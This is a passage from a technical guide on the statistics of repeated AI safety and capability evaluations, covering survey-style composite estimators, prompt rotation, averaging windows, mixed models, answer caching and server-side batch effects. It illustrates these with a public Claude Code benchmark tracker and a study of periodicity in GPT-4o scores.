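Here direct is the ordinary estimate from this month's whole sample, and change is the difference from last month among households in both samples. K sets how heavily the estimate relies on the past. It is 0.7 for the number of employed people and 0.4 for the number of unemployed people. K is higher for employed people because they are less likely to change status between months, which makes their answers more strongly correlated. The omitted adjustment adds a fraction of the difference between the two groups that have just joined or rejoined and the six that are continuing.

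A safety tester can likewise choose K separately for each quantity. A test of plain harmful requests, where most prompts either always or never fail, would justify a high K, while a test with high answer variance would justify a low one. The BLS uses composite estimates only for its monthly figures, the series they were designed for, and uses the ordinary weights for quarterly and annual averages.

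A composite estimator needs the previous period's result, which may be missing. In October 2025 a lapse in government funding stopped the household survey, and the BLS announced that it would not collect the missing data later. For November the agency had to change its weighting method. The standard error of the unemployment rate was 1.06 times its usual size, and the BLS warned that slightly larger errors might persist for a few months. The increase was small, partly because the survey's precision comes mostly from its sample size. A tester whose servers fail for a week would lose the benefit of the composite estimator for that week, but could restart from the plain failure rate.

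Household surveys also have rotation bias, in which people answer differently because they have been interviewed before. A frozen model has no memory of earlier batches, so its answers won't change for that reason. But a developer who knows which prompts will return may tune the model on them.

### Updates that change some prompts more than others

The gains from overlap depend on the same prompts staying difficult from week to week. This holds if the model doesn't change, or if an update shifts every prompt's failure probability by the same amount, which is the simple case that Kolenikov and Angeles give. But real updates often target particular behaviours. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, for instance, targeted sensitive conversations, and could have changed those answers a great deal without changing answers to requests about explosives.

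Miller's sample-size formula includes a term for this, which he writes as ω². It is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the change in failure probability. With K answers per prompt before the update and K after it,

$$\text{Var}(\text{change}) = \frac{\omega^2 + (\text{answer variance before} + \text{answer variance after})/K}{n}$$

If every prompt changes by the same amount, ω² is zero. Otherwise ω² adds to the variance, and extra answers can't reduce it because the formula doesn't divide it by K.

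Suppose an update leaves the overall failure rate and rho where they were, but the prompts' failure probabilities before and after it have a correlation of only 0.5. The correlation between a grade from before the update and one from after it then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and ω² is 0.0192. The standard errors for a change measured on the same 500 prompts become:

| Answers per prompt, before and after | Every prompt changes equally | Prompts change unequally |
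|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.62 |

An uneven update reduces precision as much as replacing half the prompts when each prompt gets one answer, and far more when each gets many. A tester who planned on an error of 0.28 points, based on repeated runs of a frozen model, would have an error of 0.68. Adding prompts is more efficient than adding answers per prompt. Using 1,000 prompts with one answer each gives an error of 0.76, the same as 500 prompts with four answers each, with half as many answers in total.

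The last column applies to the population rate. The middle column applies to the change on these 500 prompts, even if the update affected some prompts more than others, because the test includes all of them. Miller's standard error from paired differences automatically includes ω², so it is too large for the fixed set.

An update's effect on individual prompts may matter more than the average change. If a model fails on 4% of prompts both before and after an update but fails on different prompts, the weekly rate stays the same, although some users now get unsafe answers that they didn't get before. Counting flips, the prompts whose result changes between two runs, can reveal this. Two runs of an unchanged model should produce about 19 flips in 500 prompts. An update that completely reshuffled which prompts the model fails on would produce about 38, with no change in the overall rate. A partial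 reshuffle like the one in the table would produce about 29, roughly two standard deviations above normal. Asking every prompt twice to estimate rho also gives the tester the usual number of flips for this check.

### Moving to a new test set

Test prompts eventually need replacing because topics go out of date, prompts leak, and a set on which the model never fails can't show further improvement. The measured failure rate usually jumps when the tester replaces the set. If it was 4% on the old set and is 7% on the new one, the new prompts may be harder or the model may be worse.

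The most reliable remedy is to run both sets on the same model in the same week. The gap between the two failure rates is then due to the prompts and chance. The standard error of that gap is about 0.88 points with one answer per prompt and 0.44 with four, assuming that answers to the new prompts vary about as much as answers to the old ones. The tester can subtract the gap from later results to continue the old series. This step is still necessary if the old and new sets are random halves of one bank of 1,000 prompts, because their true failure rates would still typically differ by about 0.88 points.

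The error in the link doesn't average out over time. If the tester overestimates the gap by half a point, every later figure on the old scale is half a point too low. Errors from successive links also accumulate. If a tester replaces the set every year and measures each gap with an error of 0.44 points, the accumulated error after four replacements is about 0.88 points. The gap may also change between models, because the new set may be relatively easier or harder for a later model than for the one on which the tester measured the gap.

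Sometimes the tester cannot run both sets together, for example because the provider withdraws the old model just as the new set is introduced. The two sets then need some prompts in common. The tester uses the change on the common prompts to estimate how much the model changed, and attributes the rest of the jump in the failure rate to the difficulty of the new set. This takes many common prompts. With 100 of them, each answered once by each model, about four fail each time, and the standard error of the change is 1.96 points even if the update affected every prompt equally. The tester could not say with any confidence whether a jump from 4% to 7% came from the model or the new set. Keeping 250 prompts reduces the standard error to 1.24 points.

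The method also assumes that the common prompts still measure what they did before. The wording of an old jailbreak may have ended up in training data, so that the model refuses that wording but still complies with new versions. Suppose the failure rate on the common prompts drops from 4% to 2% for this reason, while the model remains as unsafe as before on prompts it hasn't seen. If the model fails on 4% of the new set, the tester will conclude that the model improved by 2 percentage points and that the new set is 2 points more difficult than the old one. Every later result converted to the old scale will then be 2 points too low.

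A rotating design has this weakness every week, because it measures change on the prompts that return. The CPS has a version of it, since households in different months of their participation give systematically different results. According to McIllece, the composite estimator turns those differences into a persistent bias. He describes the bias as undesirable but accepted in exchange for more precise estimates of monthly change, and looks for weights that reduce it without losing that precision.

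The composite formula shows how large such a bias could get in a safety series. Suppose ageing alone lowers the failure rate on returning prompts by b points each week. Even if each week's direct estimate were sound, the composite estimate would pass on a fraction K of last week's bias and a fraction K of the new b, and would settle at

$$\text{bias} = \frac{K}{1 - K} \times b$$

below the true rate. With K at 0.7 and ageing of 0.05 points a week, the series would end up about 0.12 points too low, which hardly matters. But a tester who only ever adds the change on the common prompts to last week's figure has in effect set K to 1, and the bias then has no limit. After a year the series would be 2.6 points too low, on a true failure rate of 4%. Giving the direct estimate some weight every week keeps the bias bounded.

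Rotation also lets the tester check for ageing. If the prompts come from one bank in random order and have not aged, those on their first appearance should fail as often as those on their fourth. A lasting gap between the two groups, in the same weeks and on the same model, points to ageing. With about 63 new prompts a week, only two or three of which fail, detecting a gap of about one percentage point would take months of batches.

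## Combining batches into windows and models

Many changes are too small to see in a single week's results, so testers combine batches. They can average over all the answers from a month or a quarter, or fit a statistical model to the whole series with separate terms for prompts and weeks. Both reduce random error but can also hide a brief fault.

### How long a window should be

A window is a run of consecutive batches whose results the tester averages. With 500 fresh prompts a week, the failure rate has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points over one week, 0.44 over four weeks and 0.24 over thirteen.

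Suppose a software bug raises the failure rate from 4% to 6% for four weeks, until the provider fixes it. Any window inside those four weeks averages about 6%. A 13-week window also contains nine normal weeks, so its average rises by only 0.6 points. How easily the tester can see the fault depends on the signal, which is the rise divided by its standard error. For a fault that adds δ to the failure rate for d batches, a window of w batches gives

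$$\text{signal} = \frac{\delta}{SE} \times \begin{cases} \sqrt{w} & \text{if } w \le d \\ d/\sqrt{w} & \text{if } w \ge d \end{cases}$$

where SE is the standard error of one batch. While the window fits inside the fault, lengthening it keeps the rise the same and reduces the standard error. Once the window is longer than the fault, extra batches shrink the rise in proportion to w, but the standard error only in proportion to √w. The signal is therefore strongest when the window is exactly as long as the fault.

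| Window | Rise in the average (points) | Standard error (points) | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.0 | 0.88 | 2.3 |
| 4 weeks | 2.0 | 0.44 | 4.6 |
| 13 weeks | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| 52 weeks | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.3 |

These figures assume that the tester knows the normal rate is 4%. The best window still has the same length as the fault if the tester reuses prompts.

A window that is k times too long or k times too short for a fault keeps 1/√k of the maximum signal, so a window off by a factor of four loses half. Nobody knows in advance how long a fault will last, so it makes sense to check several windows at once. If the windows are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 batches long, one of them always keeps at least 84% of the signal for any fault of up to 16 batches. Windows of a day, a week and a month leave bigger gaps. A three-day fault keeps 58% of its signal in a one-day window and 65% in a seven-day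 window. Each extra window also adds another chance of a false alarm, which the alarm threshold has to allow for.

Fixed calendar windows can also split a fault. If the four bad weeks start halfway through one four-week block, two of them fall in that block and two in the next. Each block's average then rises by 1 point instead of 2.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window moves forward one batch at a time, so at some point it lines up with any fault of its own length. The drawback is that neighbouring points on the chart are nearly the same measurement. Two 30-day averages taken one day apart share 29 days of data. If the days are independent, the correlation between two averages of w days taken k days apart is

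$$\text{correlation} = \frac{w - k}{w}$$

which is 0.97 for 30-day averages one day apart. The change from one point to the next is just the newest day's result minus the result that dropped out, divided by 30.

A 30-day rolling average looks more precise on a chart than it is, because consecutive averages share 29 of their 30 days. If each day's result has a standard error of 7 points, about what 50 pass/fail tasks give, the average has a standard error of 1.3 points but typically moves by only about 0.3 points a day. The line therefore looks smooth, and random error can easily look like a trend. A year of daily testing produces 336 points on the chart but only about 12 separate 30-day periods.

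For the same reason, an alarm that stays on for ten days isn't ten independent pieces of evidence. If chance alone has put today's 30-day average 2.5 standard errors below the normal rate, tomorrow's average has a 96% chance of still being more than 1.96 standard errors below it. The average also changes when old results leave the window, so it goes up thirty days after a bad day even though nothing has improved.

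A tester who wants to compare two periods should choose windows that don't overlap, or allow for the shared days. Two 30-day averages taken a week apart share 23 days, which cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The result is 7/30 of the difference between the average for the newest week and the average for the week that dropped out.

### Overlapping windows for measuring noise

Overlap is legitimate, and even useful, for estimating the uncertainty of a long-run average. Researchers who simulate queues and factories on computers have to estimate this uncertainty when successive results from one simulation resemble each other. Successive results in a safety series may also resemble each other, and the ordinary formula for the standard error of the yearly average would then be wrong.

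One solution is to cut the series into separate windows, average each, and use the variation among those averages. Most of the correlation between neighbouring results then falls inside the windows, where it can do little harm. In 1984 Meketon and Schmeiser proposed using every possible window instead, including the ones that overlap. (Their field calls the method overlapping batch means, and its "batches" are what this section calls windows.) For a series of n weekly results with mean x̄, the variance of the overall mean is approximately

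$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) \approx \frac{m}{(n-m+1)(n-m)} \sum_{i} (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2$$

where m is the number of weeks per window and x̄ᵢ is the average of window i. Alexopoulos, Goldsman and Wilson (2011), in *Overlapping Batch Means*, explain that this estimate has about the same bias as the one from separate windows but only about two-thirds of its variance.

A year of weekly results contains 13 separate four-week windows but 49 overlapping ones. Using the overlapping windows reduces the typical error of the estimated variance from about 41% to about 34%, which is about as precise as an estimate from 19 separate windows. Counting them as 49 independent results would therefore repeat the mistake described above. Overlapping windows still give a valid estimate because sharing weeks doesn't change how much each window's average varies, though it does reduce how much information each extra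 window adds.

If the windows are too short, neighbouring windows remain correlated, and the estimated variance is usually too small. *Batch Size Effects in the Analysis of Simulation Output* finds that when windows are longer than necessary, the ranges still contain the true mean as often as they should, but they are wider and vary more in width. The best window length grows with the cube root of the series length, so a series eight times as long needs windows only twice as long. All of this assumes that the true rate is constant, and a real change during the year would look like extra noise.

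### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab runs a public tracker that tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on 50 programming tasks a day from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro. The tracker measures capability rather than safety, but the same statistics apply to pass rates and failure rates. In late January 2026, Claude Code had passed 54% of 655 runs over the previous month, and MarginLab flagged the 4-point drop from a 58% baseline as statistically significant. MarginLab didn't flag one day's result of 50%, because the 8-point drop was below the 14-point threshold for a single day.

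The result drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, which frontpage reproduces. Several commenters quoted MarginLab's description of its method. It modelled each run as an independent yes/no trial and computed 95% ranges for each day, week and month. On those assumptions, the smallest significant fall is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{\text{number of runs}}}$$

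which is 13.7 points for 50 runs and 3.8 points for 655. MarginLab's decisions therefore follow from its assumptions. Later thresholds were a little more lenient for longer periods. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400, where the formula would lead from 13.8 to 5.2 and 2.6.

The first assumption is that the baseline is known exactly. One commenter objected that the baseline was itself a measurement, and that MarginLab should have computed a range for the difference between the two rates. The effect of this depends on how many runs produced the 58%:

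| Runs behind the baseline | Smallest significant fall over 655 runs (points) |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 3.8 |
| 5,500 | 4.0 |
| 655 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 14.2 |

The 4-point fall is significant only if the baseline comes from at least about 5,500 runs. At 50 runs a day, that would take 110 days, but Opus 4.5, the model Claude Code was using, had been out for only about two months.

The second assumption is that the runs are independent. They probably weren't, because 655 runs on the same 50 tasks would repeat each task about 13 times. The effect on the threshold depends on which tasks the baseline used. If it used the same tasks, their difficulty cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between two attempts at one task, and 655 runs behind the baseline, the threshold falls back to 3.8 points and the result is significant after all. If the baseline used a different set of 50 tasks, the threshold is about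 14 points. Runs on the same day can also share conditions such as server load, which the formula doesn't include.

A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the discussion that the company had found a fault in the tool's harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Anthropic had introduced the fault on January 26 and reversed it on January 28. The tracker appeared to have detected a real problem.

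The monthly figure is weak evidence of that problem, though. A fall from 58% to 54% over 655 runs means about 26 extra failures. If the fault lasted for three daily batches and lowered the pass rate by 8 points in each, it caused about 12 of them. To cause all 26, it would have had to lower the pass rate to about 40% on those days. If the loss was 8 points, the pass rate over the other 505 runs was about 55%, only 1.3 standard errors below the baseline, so chance could easily explain the rest of the fall.

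A three-day window would have been better for detecting this fault. An 8-point fall over 150 runs has a signal of 2.0, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. At 50 runs a day, the signal is 1.1 for a single day, 1.3 for a week and 0.6 for a month. Even the ideal window would have given only about an even chance of detecting a fault of this size.

Ofir Press, a co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro is modelled on, criticised the sample size. He said he would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and average the scores. Those 1,500 to 3,000 daily runs would lower the one-day threshold to between 1.8 and 2.5 points, making an 8-point fall obvious within a day. MarginLab's operator put the cost of 50 tasks at $100 to $150 at Anthropic's API prices, so Press's design would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

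Press also named overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Other commenters replied that a tracker should measure this variation, since users get the worse answers too. The effect of overload is noise if the series tracks the model, but it is part of the result if the series tracks the service, in which case testing several times a day gives a fairer average.

### Models with prompt and batch effects

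Averaging treats all answers alike, but a tester also knows which prompt and which week each answer came from. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) uses this information. A simple one for the weekly safety series is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + \text{prompt effect} + \text{batch effect}$$

where p is the probability of an unsafe answer to a given prompt in a given week. The left side is the log-odds of failure. It can take any value, so the terms on the right can never produce a probability below 0 or above 1. Each prompt has an effect that applies every time the tester uses it, and each week has an effect that applies to all its answers. The model treats the effects as random draws from two bell curves, one for prompts and one for weeks, and estimates how wide the curves are.

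Military testers use mixed-effects models for results that vary from day to day. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that the simplest version accounts for those differences while still allowing conclusions about days without tests. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a related model to analyse safe and unsafe answers. A simpler method based on paired comparisons ranked 61 model configurations in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81), but it couldn't separate the difficulty of a prompt from the difficulty added by the language.

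Keller and colleagues fitted generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 models on three capability benchmarks, separating the variance between prompts from the variance between answers to the same prompt. Two of the tasks, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments were logically valid, had similar average scores of about 83%. According to NIST, results on the table problems varied more between questions but were more consistent on each one. A tester tracking changes would therefore gain more from reusing the table problems than from reusing the validity questions.

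A GLMM also handles partly replaced prompts without a separate formula. If this week's batch contains many prompts that failed before, the prompt effects account for some of its failures, so the estimated batch effect is smaller. The composite estimator makes the same kind of correction.

### How batches share information

The model estimates each week's failure rate partly from that week's answers and partly from all the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. With fresh prompts, the result for one week is approximately

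$$\text{estimate} = \text{long-run rate} + W \times (\text{measured rate} - \text{long-run rate}), \qquad W = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where τ is the typical difference between a week's true rate and the long-run rate. Suppose the long-run rate is 4%, τ is 0.5 points and this week's measured rate is 6%. W is then 0.25, and the estimate is 4.5%. With 5,000 answers instead of 500, W would be 0.77 and the estimate 5.5%.

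Over many weeks, these estimates are closer to the truth than the measured rates are, with a typical error of 0.43 points instead of 0.88. But people who run a safety series often care most about an unusual week, and partial pooling moves the estimates for unusual weeks towards the average. If the true rate was 6% this week, the estimate will be about 1.5 points too low on average. It is safer to base alarms on the measured rates and use the pooled estimates to describe the series.

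W depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a short series. If τ is 0.5 points, the measured weekly rates have a standard deviation of about 1.01 points, which is about 15% above the 0.88 expected if the true rate never changes. With 13 weeks of data, chance alone can easily shift the measured standard deviation by 20%. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found a similar problem on several capability benchmarks, where the range for the variance between AI models included zero, so the data were consistent with no real differences between the models.

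A Bayesian model combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different values were beforehand. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a software package from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They recommend it particularly when each evaluation has fewer than about 20 data points. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They chose a prior under which the two kinds of question probably had similar pass rates, but there were enough answers to outweigh it, and the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

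The same prior could distort the results of a weekly safety series. At a 4% failure rate, it strongly favours values of τ below about 0.75 percentage points. Thirteen batches with about 20 failures each can't outweigh it as easily as 8,000 answers can, so the estimate for a week with a much higher failure rate would be pulled too far towards the average. A tester should set the prior from past series, or at least check how much the results change with a wider one.

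Partial pooling can also change the quantity that the model estimates. In the same example, the plain average over all the answers would be about 78%, because there were five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The model's overall estimate lies midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance, but the two figures measure different quantities, since the plain average weights every answer equally and the model's estimate weights every domain equally. A tester whose weekly batches differ in size also has to choose whether to weight answers or batches equally.

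### When the model is wrong

The simple GLMM ignores the order of the weeks. Suppose the failure rate is 4% for ten weeks and then 8% for three. The model would estimate about 7% for each of the three bad weeks, even if they were scattered across the quarter. A tester who knows when an update happened can add a term for it. Otherwise, the model can center each week's effect on the previous week's, so that consecutive bad weeks raise each other's estimates.

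Converting μ directly from log-odds into a percentage can also understate the population failure rate. If that rate is 4% and the same-prompt correlation is 0.5, a GLMM with bell-shaped prompt effects implies that the median prompt fails only about once in 2,500 answers, and a few difficult prompts produce nearly all the failures. Converting μ gives the median prompt's rate of about 0.04%, which is a hundredth of the population rate. To get the population rate, the tester has to compute p for prompts across the whole bell curve and then average.

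The share of variance due to prompts also depends on the scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that ordinary linear models, applied to pass/fail data, overstate random noise and understate the effects of tasks and models. In the weekly example, a linear model would attribute 50% of the variance to prompts and a log-odds model about 84%. But 50% is the right figure for planning a series, because random variation in yes/no answers adds real error to a failure rate. A tester who put 0.84 into the formula for a week-to-week change would expect a standard error of 0.50 points with reused prompts, but the actual value is 0.88.

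Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two AI models differ if their 95% ranges don't overlap, and that they perform equally well if one range lies inside the other. Both rules need care, and the first is too strict for tracking changes. Results from two weekly batches of 500 fresh prompts each would have to differ by about 3.4 points for their ranges not to overlap, whereas a direct test of the difference needs only 2.4.

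The second rule is worse because, with less data, it is easier to meet. Two failures in 50 prompts give a range of about 1% to 13%, which contains the whole range for 20 failures in 500. The rule would therefore treat the two failure rates as equal, even though the smaller batch's true rate could plausibly be 10%. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and to conclude that two rates are equivalent only if the range for their difference excludes anything larger.

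HiBayES includes a list of checks, several of which test whether the computation has settled on a stable answer. A model with the wrong structure can still pass all of these. To compare structures, Luettgau and colleagues use WAIC, a score that estimates how well each model would predict new data. A tester could use it to compare a model with weekly effects against one without them. WAIC only ranks the candidates, so the tester should also simulate series from the top-ranked model and check that they resemble the real one, particularly in how often high weeks come in a row.

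## When successive batches are not independent

Averaging several batches reduces random error because high results in some weeks tend to cancel low results in others, but this works only if the errors in different weeks are unrelated. They can be related if the test returns stored answers, if conditions on the provider's servers affect a whole batch, if the grader repeats its mistakes, or if developers use one batch's failures to fix the model that the next batch tests. The usual standard errors are then wrong, and normally too small.

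### Stored answers

Testing software can cache a model's answers and return them when the same request comes up again. This saves money during debugging, but in a repeated series it can fill later batches with copies of earlier answers. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, part of the documentation for the testing framework Inspect, cached answers are kept for one week by default when a tester turns caching on. In a daily series with a fixed set of prompts, the model would answer on the first day and the next six batches would be copies, so a year's chart would have 365 points but only about 52 measurements. In a weekly series, the copies expire at about the time the next batch starts, so some prompts could get last week's answers and others new ones.

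Inspect compares the model name, prompt, settings, tools and repetition number to determine whether two requests are the same. Repeated answers within a batch have different repetition numbers, so the cache keeps them separate. But the first answer to a prompt on Tuesday has the same number as the first answer on Monday, so the cache treats them as one request. The model name can also be an alias that the provider redirects to a newer version, and the cache would then hide the update for up to a week. Inspect's documentation recommends using the name of a specific version, but that doesn't help if the provider changes its servers without changing the version.

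Turning the cache off solves the problem, but a cache is useful when a run crashes halfway. Inspect lets testers add their own label to the comparison. If the label is the batch's date, an interrupted batch can resume from its stored answers, and the next batch still generates new ones.

Dai, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows*, propose a more general design in which the programmer marks each use of the model as repeatable or independent. When they tried it on a program that repairs ambiguous coding problems, the first run cost $1.10 and replaying its stored answers cost nothing. A safety tester could replay stored answers to regrade old batches without querying the model again.

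### Conditions on the provider's servers

A batch effect is a shift shared by all answers in one batch, caused by conditions at the time of the run that the tester usually can't see. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that successive requests often go to different chips and share a server with a changing mix of other requests.

Researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced, on 29 of the endpoints. The method can detect a single step of further training, so many of these changes may have had no effect on safety. It costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and a tester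 could run it alongside the weekly batch. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that would have affected some batches much more than others. From August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31. If the failure rate had been 8% on the wrong servers and 4% elsewhere, a batch run in the worst hour would have had an expected failure rate of 4.64%, compared with 4.03% in early August.

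Anthropic also describes the routing as "sticky", so follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. If this applied to entire batches, 16% of the batches in such an hour would have had a rate of 8% and the rest 4%. The average would still be 4.6%, but the underlying rate would vary between batches with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, in addition to sampling noise. A tester who ran one batch would probably have seen nothing unusual.

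### How a batch effect limits the information in a batch

More answers reduce the random error from prompts and answers, but they all share the same batch effect. If s² is the variance of one grade (0.0384 in the running example), n the number of answers to different prompts and σ the standard deviation of the batch effect, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{batch rate}) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma^2$$

The effective sample size is s² divided by this variance:

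$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2/n + \sigma^2} < \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the batch effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, σ² is 0.000025. The 500 answers then give as much precision as 377 independent answers, and the standard error rises from 0.88 to 1.01 points. A single batch of any size can't give more precision than 0.0384/0.000025 = 1,536 independent answers.

| Answers in the batch | σ = 0.25 points | σ = 0.5 points | σ = 1 point |
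|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 462 | 377 | 217 |
| 1,000 | 860 | 606 | 277 |
| 5,000 | 2,757 | 1,175 | 357 |
| No limit | 6,144 | 1,536 | 384 |

Reusing prompts doesn't remove the batch effect, which raises the standard error of a week-to-week change on the same 500 prompts from 0.88 to 1.13 points.

Spreading the batch over time helps more than enlarging it. If the tester sends a seventh of the prompts each day, and conditions vary independently from day to day, the 500 answers provide as much information as 478 independent ones. A single session would need about 690 answers to provide the same amount.

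### Errors that persist from week to week

Server conditions can last for several weeks, so neighbouring batches may have similar batch effects. This is autocorrelation. In the simplest model, a first-order series, the correlation between one batch and the next is φ, and the correlation between batches k weeks apart is φᵏ. The variance of a long-run average is then larger than for independent batches by a factor of

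$$1 + 2(\phi + \phi^2 + \phi^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}$$

The 2 appears because every pair of batches contributes its covariance twice. The factor is 1.5 at φ = 0.2, 3 at φ = 0.5 and 9 at φ = 0.8. At φ = 0.5, a year of 52 batches estimates the yearly average about as precisely as 17 independent batches would.

Putting the correlation between consecutive failure rates into this formula would understate the problem. Measured rates contain a lot of random error from prompts and answers, which doesn't carry over to the next week if the prompts are fresh. If the batch effect is 0.5 points with a φ of 0.5, the correlation between consecutive failure rates is only 0.12, which would give a factor of 1.3. The correct factor is 1.5, because the correlation starts low but fades as slowly as the batch effect does. The standard error of the yearly average is 0.17 points, compared with 0.14 if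 the batch effects were independent and 0.12 if there were no batch effects.

### Checking a series for dependence

An autocorrelation plot shows how strongly a series correlates with itself one week later, two weeks later and so on. If the batches are independent, about 95% of these correlations should fall within 1.96/√(number of batches) of zero. That range is ±0.27 for a year of weekly batches, so the plot would usually miss a correlation of 0.12. Detecting it half the time would take about five years of weekly batches.

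Rotating prompts also produce autocorrelation, independently of the servers. With the four-eight-four pattern, neighbouring batches have a correlation of 0.38 from shared prompts alone. The correlation peaks again at 0.25 for batches 12 weeks apart, which share half their prompts. A test that always uses the same prompts does not have this pattern, because a difficult set raises every week's rate equally.

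Running the same 500 prompts twice on one day is a more direct check. An unchanged model should produce the usual 19 or so flips. If there are none, the second run almost certainly came from a cache. If there are many more than 19, conditions probably vary within the day. With several such pairs, the tester can compare the typical difference between runs on the same day with the typical difference between weeks. If a batch effect of 0.5 points lasts all day, the typical difference is 0.88 points within a day and 1.13 points between weeks.

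The third check is the dispersion ratio, which is the variance of the weekly failure rates divided by the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n. With fresh prompts and independent batches, it should be about 1. Batch effects raise it. Reusing prompts lowers it to 1 minus the same-prompt correlation, because differences between prompts no longer add to the variation from week to week.

| Design | No batch effect | Batch effect of 0.5 points |
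|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Same prompts | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Prompt reuse lowers the ratio and batch effects raise it, so the two can cancel out. With the same prompts every week and a batch effect of 0.62 points, the ratio is 1, as if the batches were independent. A tester who reuses prompts should therefore compare the ratio with 0.5 instead of 1, and setting that baseline requires an estimate of the same-prompt correlation. Using new templates every week also raises the ratio, even if conditions are stable.

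*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows that the same answers can look either too regular or too variable, depending on whether they all respond to the same question. The data are counts of the brands that language models recommend, and Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the method. Among repeated answers to the same question, the ratio of variance to mean averaged between 0.17 and 0.31, depending on the model. When he pooled different questions, it rose to between 1.40 and 1.54. These values don't carry over to failure rates because the counts come from a capped list.

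The ratio is imprecise in a short series. For independent batches with fresh prompts, 95% of ratios fall between about 0.4 and 1.9 over 13 weeks, and between 0.65 and 1.42 over a year. The 1.33 in the table is within both ranges. Reusing prompts makes the batch effect easier to detect. The ratio of 0.83 is then 1.65 times the expected 0.5, and the same limits apply to that multiple, so it exceeds the one-year limit but not the 13-week limit.

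### A three-month test of GPT-4o

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, looked for batch effects in a model that should not have changed. They used one question from the German Physics Olympiad, about how long two batteries can power two light bulbs in different circuits. It has four options, one of them correct, and a model earns a quarter of a point for each option that it correctly selects or leaves out. They asked a fixed version of GPT-4o this question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the same instructions and a temperature of 1. They lost one day to a technical failure and collected 6,930 answers.

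The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no statistically significant drift over the three months (p = 0.303). The test used Newey–West standard errors, here set to allow for correlation between results up to seven days apart. The weekly averages also barely changed.

They then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves exceeded their significance threshold, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together these waves accounted for 20.3% of the series' variance, and their sum had a peak-to-peak swing of 0.139.

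There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this with a daily rhythm whose strength varies over the week, which would produce peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and they attribute the difference between 28.0 and 30.9 to the limited resolution of the analysis.

The 20.3% overstates the evidence for these rhythms. The analysis tested 87 wavelengths, each with a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, so about four would pass even in a series with no rhythm. The 20.3% also counts only the wavelengths that passed, which are the ones that chance is most likely to have exaggerated.

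The dispersion ratio is also close to what a model with no batch effects would produce. The published figures imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The ratio of the two variances is about 1.01. If regular rhythms caused a fifth of the averages' variance, the ratio would be about 1.25, and with 702 time points chance typically moves it by only 0.05. A small rhythm could still be present.

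Even a well-established rhythm on this question would be weak evidence about the size of batch effects in a safety test. Other questions might score better when this one scores worse, and the differences would then partly cancel in a batch of 500 prompts. Getting a question partly right most of the time is also very different from refusing harmful requests 96% of the time. If the effect is real, though, one task is enough to show that a fixed model version doesn't guarantee constant performance.

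The cause is uncertain too. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers save computing power at busy times in ways that reduce quality, but they didn't test this. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) did find daily and weekly patterns in demand over a year of real traffic, but Anthropic said in its postmortem that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Tschisgale and Wulff note that running the same test on a model on the tester's own computers would help to settle the question.

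### Choosing when to run the test

A tester who runs every batch at 9 a.m. on Monday cannot detect daily or weekly cycles in the failure rate. If the rate is half a point higher at that time than on average, every batch will be biased upward by half a point, and neither the dispersion ratio nor the autocorrelation plot will show it. The bias only becomes visible when someone moves the test to another time, such as Thursday night, and the resulting shift in the failure rate then looks like a change in the model.

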